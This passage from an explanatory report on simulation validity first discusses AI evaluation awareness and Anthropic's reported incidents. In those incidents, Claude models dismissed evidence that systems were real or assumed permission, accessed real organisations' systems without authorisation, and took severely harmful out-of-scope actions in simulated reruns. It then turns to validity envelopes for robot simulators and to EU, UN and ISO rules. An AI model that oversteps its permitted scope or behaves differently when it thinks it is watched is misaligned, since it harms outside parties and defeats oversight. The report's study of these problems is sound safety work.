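Evidence on whether models act this way is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025; not the group that studied dialects), who found that compliance differed by more than 1% between the two settings in only 5 of 25 models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that models' behaviour changes little when the models say they are being tested. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models' reasoning about being tested reduced their covert actions during tests, and removing that reasoning increased them. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online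 summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing the model's internal signals of being tested made it more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception.

These results need not conflict. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that a safety claim should specify which kind of awareness the tester measured. Recognising a test, mentioning it and behaving differently because of it can each occur without the others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on one frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

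A tester might keep only the runs in which the agent doesn't mention being tested. That removes some contaminated results, but the agent may have recognised the test without saying so, and the remaining scenarios may differ from the discarded ones in other ways.

### When the simulation is real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the reverse error. In four incidents, Claude models were working on security exercises whose instructions said the models had no internet access. A configuration error had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

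Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of the incidents, which the company then considered closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It later changed its view because the models had dismissed good evidence that the systems were real. When researchers showed Claude Mythos 5 each piece of this evidence separately, without the rest of the exercise, it was much more likely to interpret the evidence as a sign of a real system. In reruns, clearer evidence did not change its actions much until it was unambiguous.

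A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real but assumed that it had permission. Anthropic reran that episode with one change at a time. The model went on to interact with the real system in 69% of unaltered reruns and in 67% when the record contained further proof that the company was real. A notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. In this case, the model's behaviour depended on how clearly its permissions were stated, not on how realistic the test was.

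Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every run with such an action, the model's output had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. The two newer models might therefore stop in a real setting, but their output can't establish that, because Claude Mythos 5 had produced the same kind of statement during the real incident. The software that ran the exercise was also meant to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all three rates.

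Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. None of them had combined mixed signals about whether the exercise was real with a task that had no permitted solution. In robotics terms, the test set did not cover the conditions in which the failure occurred.

### Which methods carry over

Paired trials work well for software because a team can restore the same database before every run. Trials with people are less closely matched, because people remember tasks they have already done, so someone else has to do the repeat. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks in each domain, and reporting whether the ranking holds. But an agent may also recognise that it is being tested when hired people play the users, and a team needs records of real use to check for that.

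The correction for a simulated average also applies here, and Bean and colleagues' results suggest how much weight it should give simulated patients. The best weight is the slope of real scores against simulated ones. Across their scenarios, that slope was 0.2 to 0.33 for choosing a course of action, so simulated patients would add a little to that estimate. The slope was about zero for naming conditions, so they would add nothing there.

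Teams can compare failures by cause, such as whether the agent lacked information, misread a policy or accepted a false assumption about permission. Agreement between several simulated users is weaker evidence, because the language models may be similarly polite and similarly inclined to volunteer details.

Distance bounds on trajectories have no useful counterpart for software agents, because two nearly identical messages can have different consequences, while two robot paths 10 cm apart usually have similar ones. In Bean and colleagues' study, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

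Engineers can still limit what an agent can do. If the payment software rejects any refund above $50, that limit holds whatever the customer writes and whether or not the agent thinks the customer is real, but only if the software works in deployment as it did in the test. Network isolation was meant to be such a limit in Anthropic's exercises, but it was missing when the models ran. Engineers therefore need to check these limits on the live system before the agent starts work.

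## Recording where a simulator may be trusted

A team that has measured its simulator's error in one set of conditions still has to keep other people from relying on it in different conditions. For example, a colleague who inherits the simulator may not know that its friction model was never checked on ice. A *validity envelope* is the set of conditions and claims for which a team has shown that its simulator is good enough. Colleagues, assessors and regulators can use the envelope only if the team writes it down along with the evidence.

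### From test results to an envelope

The team starts by deciding how much error it can accept for each claim. If a robot has to stay a metre away from a wall, an error of 20 cm may be acceptable. The same error would make the simulator useless for testing whether the robot can dock with a charger.

The team then compares the tolerance with the upper limit on the error, not with the average. If the tolerance is 20 cm, a condition with an average error of 8 cm belongs outside the envelope when the trials show only that the error stays below 25 cm. More trials might bring the condition inside. Untested conditions stay outside.

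A list of tested ranges may not show which combinations went untested. Suppose 59 random runs cover loads up to 10 kg, slopes up to 5% and speeds up to 1.5 metres per second, each spread evenly over its range. On average, only one run in a thousand will fall in the top tenth of all three ranges, so there is a 94% chance that none of the 59 does. The team would then have no evidence about a heavily loaded robot going fast down a steep slope. It should add a few runs at those extremes and report them separately, because deliberately chosen runs are not part of the random sample.

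A simulator error that is small within the tested range can exceed the tolerance outside it. A robot braking from speed $v$ with friction coefficient $\mu$ stops in about $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $g$ is 9.8 m/s². If the simulator sets $\mu=0.6$ and the true value is 0.45, the real robot stops about 6 cm further on than the simulated one at the tested speed of 1.5 m/s. At 3 m/s the difference is about 25 cm, which exceeds the 20 cm tolerance.

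### A record for a delivery robot

Here is a one-page record for an invented robot that delivers parcels along pavements:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In at least 95% of runs, the robot's smallest real clearance from a fixed obstacle is at most 20 cm less than in simulation (95% confidence) |
| Use | Rejecting unsafe routes and software versions before street trials. Simulated pass mark: 30 cm. Real requirement: 10 cm |
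| Conditions | Dry paving, daylight, slopes up to 5%, loads up to 10 kg, speeds up to 1.5 m/s |
| Evidence | 59 paired runs on randomly drawn routes, October 2026; largest shortfall 14 cm. Eight extra runs at maximum load, slope and speed; largest shortfall 17 cm |
| Versions | Simulator 4.2 (friction 0.6), policy 7.1, robot model C with standard tyres |
| Outside the envelope | Wet leaves. In 12 paired runs, the real robot came up to 36 cm closer to the obstacle than the simulated one. Likely cause: the simulator uses the dry friction value everywhere |
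| Claims not supported | Clearance from moving people; the share of deliveries completed; the rate of rare failures |
| New validation needed after | A new policy, friction model, tyre or brake; a move to another city; ten or more shortfalls above 20 cm in the monthly check of 100 real deliveries |
| Approved by | Head of safety, who did not build the simulator |

The tolerance depends on how the simulator is used. Here, a simulated run passes only if the robot stays at least 30 cm from every obstacle, while the real requirement is 10 cm. The simulator can therefore overstate the clearance by up to 20 cm without passing a run that would fail in reality. The largest overstatement in 59 random pairs of simulated and real runs was 14 cm, which is 6 cm below the limit and supports the claim that the simulator is accurate enough for this use.

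One run in 20 may still exceed the tolerance, which is far too often to support a claim about people's safety. The company can use this record to reject a bad route before sending out a robot, but it would need other evidence before letting the robot drive unsupervised.

Wet leaves are outside the envelope because the team tested them and found that the error was too large. The 36 cm shortfall is about what the stopping formula gives if the real friction coefficient is 0.2. The engineers could give leaf-covered paving its own friction value, but they would then need new paired runs to test it.

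Repeating all 59 pairs after every software update would be expensive, but ten are enough to expose a large change. If a new policy exceeds the tolerance in 30% of runs, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten pairs will show it. At 10% of runs, the chance falls to 65%. Ten pairs within tolerance may therefore justify further work with the new version, but they aren't enough to extend the claim to it.

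Each month, engineers check the simulator by re-creating real deliveries in it. The check allows some large errors because the claim allows them too. If 5% of runs exceeded the tolerance, only about 3% of batches of 100 would contain ten or more such runs.

### Assigning tests to simulators, rigs and tracks

Once each simulator has an envelope, engineers can use it to decide where to run a test. Doing this by hand is impractical for large sets of driving tests. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, cite a calculation of $10^{31}$ possible test cases for one set of scenarios, which a reduction method would cut to 120 million. They propose giving each test to the cheapest set-up that is valid for it:

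1. List the simulators, hardware rigs and test vehicles that can run the system under test.
2. Predict what the test will demand, such as how hard the car will brake, and rule out components that are not valid in that range.
3. Combine the remaining components into complete set-ups, checking whether connecting them introduces new errors.
4. Give each set-up a cost, including preparation time.
5. Choose the cheapest.
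6. Run the test.
7. Check whether any component left its valid range during the run.
8. If one did, discard the result, widen the predicted range and return to step 2.

In one example, a motorway driving system runs on its real control unit. Another car overtakes and moves into its lane 20 metres ahead. A software-only simulator can't be used because the control unit can't connect to it. The remaining options are a hardware rig with a simple model of vehicle motion, a hardware rig with a detailed model, and a real test car, with illustrative costs of 3, 4 and 8 respectively.

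The engineers expect the system to brake gently, with a sideways acceleration of at most 0.5 m/s². They choose the simple model because it is valid up to 3 m/s². But the system swerves into another lane and reaches 3.5 m/s², so the result is invalid even if the car avoided a collision. With the higher requirement, step 2 rules out the simple model, so the engineers repeat the test with the detailed model, which is valid up to 8 m/s².

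Repeating the invalid runs matters because they are the ones in which the car did something unexpected. If engineers discarded them without rerunning them, the results would make the system look more predictable than it is.

Step 7 can catch only departures from ranges that someone has defined. If a simulator models all paving as dry, the check will flag nothing when the delivery robot brakes on leaves. Steimle and colleagues acknowledge that engineers lack accepted measures of validity for most components, including simulated sensors, and for the effects of connecting them. A fully automated version of the method would have to reject every component without an objectively established range. Until objective ranges exist, experts have to set them by judgement.

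A physical test isn't automatically valid either. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) requires a safety case to document the validation of its tools, including track targets and measuring equipment. The pedestrian dummy in the track tests by Fremont and colleagues, for example, needed such validation because it was started by hand.

### The EU's credibility assessment

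In the EU, a validity envelope is part of the approval process for driverless vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the driving systems of fully automated passenger and goods vehicles in certain uses, such as shuttles in a defined area and automated parking. Part 4 of its Annex III sets out how a manufacturer must show that its simulation is credible, and requires the assessment to "define the envelope in which the virtual tool can be used" to support approval.

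It covers five properties:

- *Capability*: what the simulation can do, and the risks of using it.
- *Accuracy*: how well it reproduces the target data.
- *Correctness*: how sound and robust its data and algorithms are.
- *Usability*: what training and experience its users need.
- *Fitness for purpose*: how well it suits the assessment and the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to operate.

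The manufacturer has to collect the evidence in a "simulation handbook" and keep it up to date for as long as it uses the simulation:

| Subject | Required evidence |
|---|---|
| Management | Changes and internal reviews for each release; a stored copy of every version used for certification; a way to trace each result to its version |
| Staff | Grounds for confidence in the people who validate the simulation and the people who use it |
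| Data | The data behind validation and calibration, their quality, and proof that they cover the functions simulated |
| Analysis | Assumptions, limitations, scope and sources of uncertainty |
| Verification | Checks for coding and numerical errors, and an analysis of which parameters most affect the results |
| Validation | Comparisons with real data, with stated measures and thresholds, in scenarios that cover as much of the relevant operating conditions as possible |
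| Uncertainty | Estimates for the inputs, parameters and model structure, carried through to the results |

If the results are uncertain, the manufacturer must add suitable safety margins when it uses them.

The regulation does not prescribe a method for finding the most important parameters. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) describes the Morris method, which needs relatively few simulation runs. Engineers set all the parameters to random values, change them one at a time and record how much the result changes, then repeat from other random starting points. With 20 parameters and ten starting points, this takes 210 runs. A parameter with a large average effect needs careful measurement. If its effect varies widely between starting points, it may interact with other parameters, as delay and friction can when a robot catches objects.

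The manufacturer must also justify why its "tolerance for sim-real correlation" is acceptable for the purpose of the test. "Correlation" here seems to mean agreement in general, because the suggested measures include positions, speeds, detection rates and when braking begins. The manufacturer chooses the threshold during its own analysis and then shows that the simulation meets it. For the delivery robot, the justification would be the difference between the 30 cm pass mark and the 10 cm requirement.

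Some provisions are weaker than they appear. One lets the manufacturer validate models of the sensors, the vehicle and its surroundings separately, without validating the whole, if that suits the purpose of the simulation. But Barbedienne and colleagues warn that acceptable errors in the parts can add up to an unacceptable one. If a simulated camera and a simulated brake each respond 50 milliseconds too early, each error shortens the simulated stopping distance by 0.7 metres at 50 km/h. Each would meet a one-metre tolerance, but together they overstate the stopping margin by 1.4 metres.

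Another provision requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulation to perform "in the same manner" in scenarios outside the validated scope. Tests can't guarantee this, and the stopping-distance example shows why a team can't simply assume it. A sentence about staff is also ambiguous. It could forbid the approval authority from overruling the manufacturer's judgement of its own experts, or from simply accepting that judgement.

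The authority must assess the documents and may also run physical tests of the complete simulation tool. But it must conduct or witness physical tests of the vehicle, because Part 3 of the annex rules out approval based on simulation alone.

The consolidated text of March 2026 leaves these requirements in Part 4 unchanged. The amending act, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), replaces a figure in Part 1 of Annex III and a rule about suppliers in Part 2, and adds an Annex V on automated parking. In Annex V, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the parking system, whereas in Part 4 the manufacturer still sets the threshold for the simulator.

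### The UN regulations and ISO/PAS 34506

The UN's vehicle regulation forum endorsed two broader sets of rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each vehicle type before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

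Manufacturers would have to show that their driving systems pose no unreasonable risk, using simulation, track tests and road trials. Their test environments, including virtual ones, must meet what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls "strict credibility criteria". These criteria are not a fixed numerical standard. Japan's representative explained in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

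According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft global regulation would require manufacturers to state each simulator's scope, assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors and explain any disagreement with real results. The draft requires quality in proportion to the risk but sets no minimum fidelity. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software and so benefits from such rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would spell out the duty to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain.

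London's title is premature, because No. 185 is legally still a draft in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, opened a six-month objection period that runs until the end of January 2027. The UN will treat the regulation as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object in that time, and it would enter into force on the day of its adoption. Even then, it won't bind parties that have objected or have given notice that they will not apply it from that date. UN News had expected the new rules to take effect about a month after the June vote, which conflicts with the notice.

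By contrast, manufacturers have to follow the global regulation, No. 26, only where national law adopts it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, explains that the forum's vote formally establishes such a regulation. Each party then starts its own national process to adopt all or part of it, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't.

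Neither the EU nor the UN approach gives manufacturers a standard procedure for qualifying a simulator. A new specification from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO/PAS 34506, is meant to supply one. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the specification qualifies virtual test environments at three levels: performance, development process and use. In the delivery robot's record, the paired runs concern performance, and the version numbers and approval concern the development process. The list of unsupported claims concerns use, since even an accurate simulator can mislead someone who relies on it for wet leaves.

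Manufacturers can use the specification to support an application under No. 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements. It may also need to expand, and a representative of Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to it, hopes it will develop to cover the latest simulation methods. An obvious test would be whether it can cover learned video simulators, whose friction values engineers can't inspect.

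After a test environment is qualified, the models inside it still need work. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) describes a separate handbook for a simulated sensor and anticipates similar documents for every other element of the simulation. The sensor handbook has to show that the model is credible in the particular simulator that uses it, so a supplier can't validate a camera model once and declare it valid everywhere.

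### Documented process and measured agreement

A critic could object that a manufacturer can satisfy these rules with good paperwork even if its simulator predicts poorly. It could trace every release, train all its staff and still choose a tolerance so generous that a poor simulator meets it. Barbedienne and colleagues compared five frameworks for assessing simulations, including the EU regulation and a NASA standard, and found that all five rely largely on what developers report about their own work, with few ways for anyone else to verify it. They call the EU's rules "general and qualitative".

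The usual reply is that no single numerical threshold would suit every claim. A 20 cm error is acceptable when the delivery robot encounters fixed obstacles, but not when it docks with a charger. A correlation threshold would be no better, because a simulator can rank policies perfectly and still overstate every success rate by 30 percentage points. London adds that simulators are hard to compare because their accuracy depends on how they are configured, and suggests this is probably why the UN draft sets no threshold. An industry group is working on standard measures of simulation quality.

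This is a good reason to keep a universal threshold out of the law, but a manufacturer should still give a number for each claim and the trials it is based on. The delivery robot's record fits on a page and gives a tolerance, a measured error and the number of runs, all of which an assessor can dispute. Lambertenghi and colleagues also call for evaluation specific to each claim.

The manufacturer still needs to document its process. A measured error is worthless if nobody knows which version of the simulator produced it. For events too dangerous to stage, such as a collision with a person, code checks and sensitivity analysis may provide much of the available evidence. In those cases, the record should state that nobody has measured the simulator's error, and the manufacturer should use larger safety margins.

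A harder problem is the manufacturer's conflict of interest, because it chooses the tolerance, the scenarios and the data. An approval authority could reduce this conflict by using the physical tests it already has to conduct or witness in the EU. Before each test, the manufacturer would file its tolerance and its simulated prediction, and the authority would choose the exact speed, distance and timing. Each test would then also be a paired trial that the manufacturer had not selected. A few dozen such trials could show whether the error stated in the handbook is roughly right, but they could not establish the rate of rare failures.
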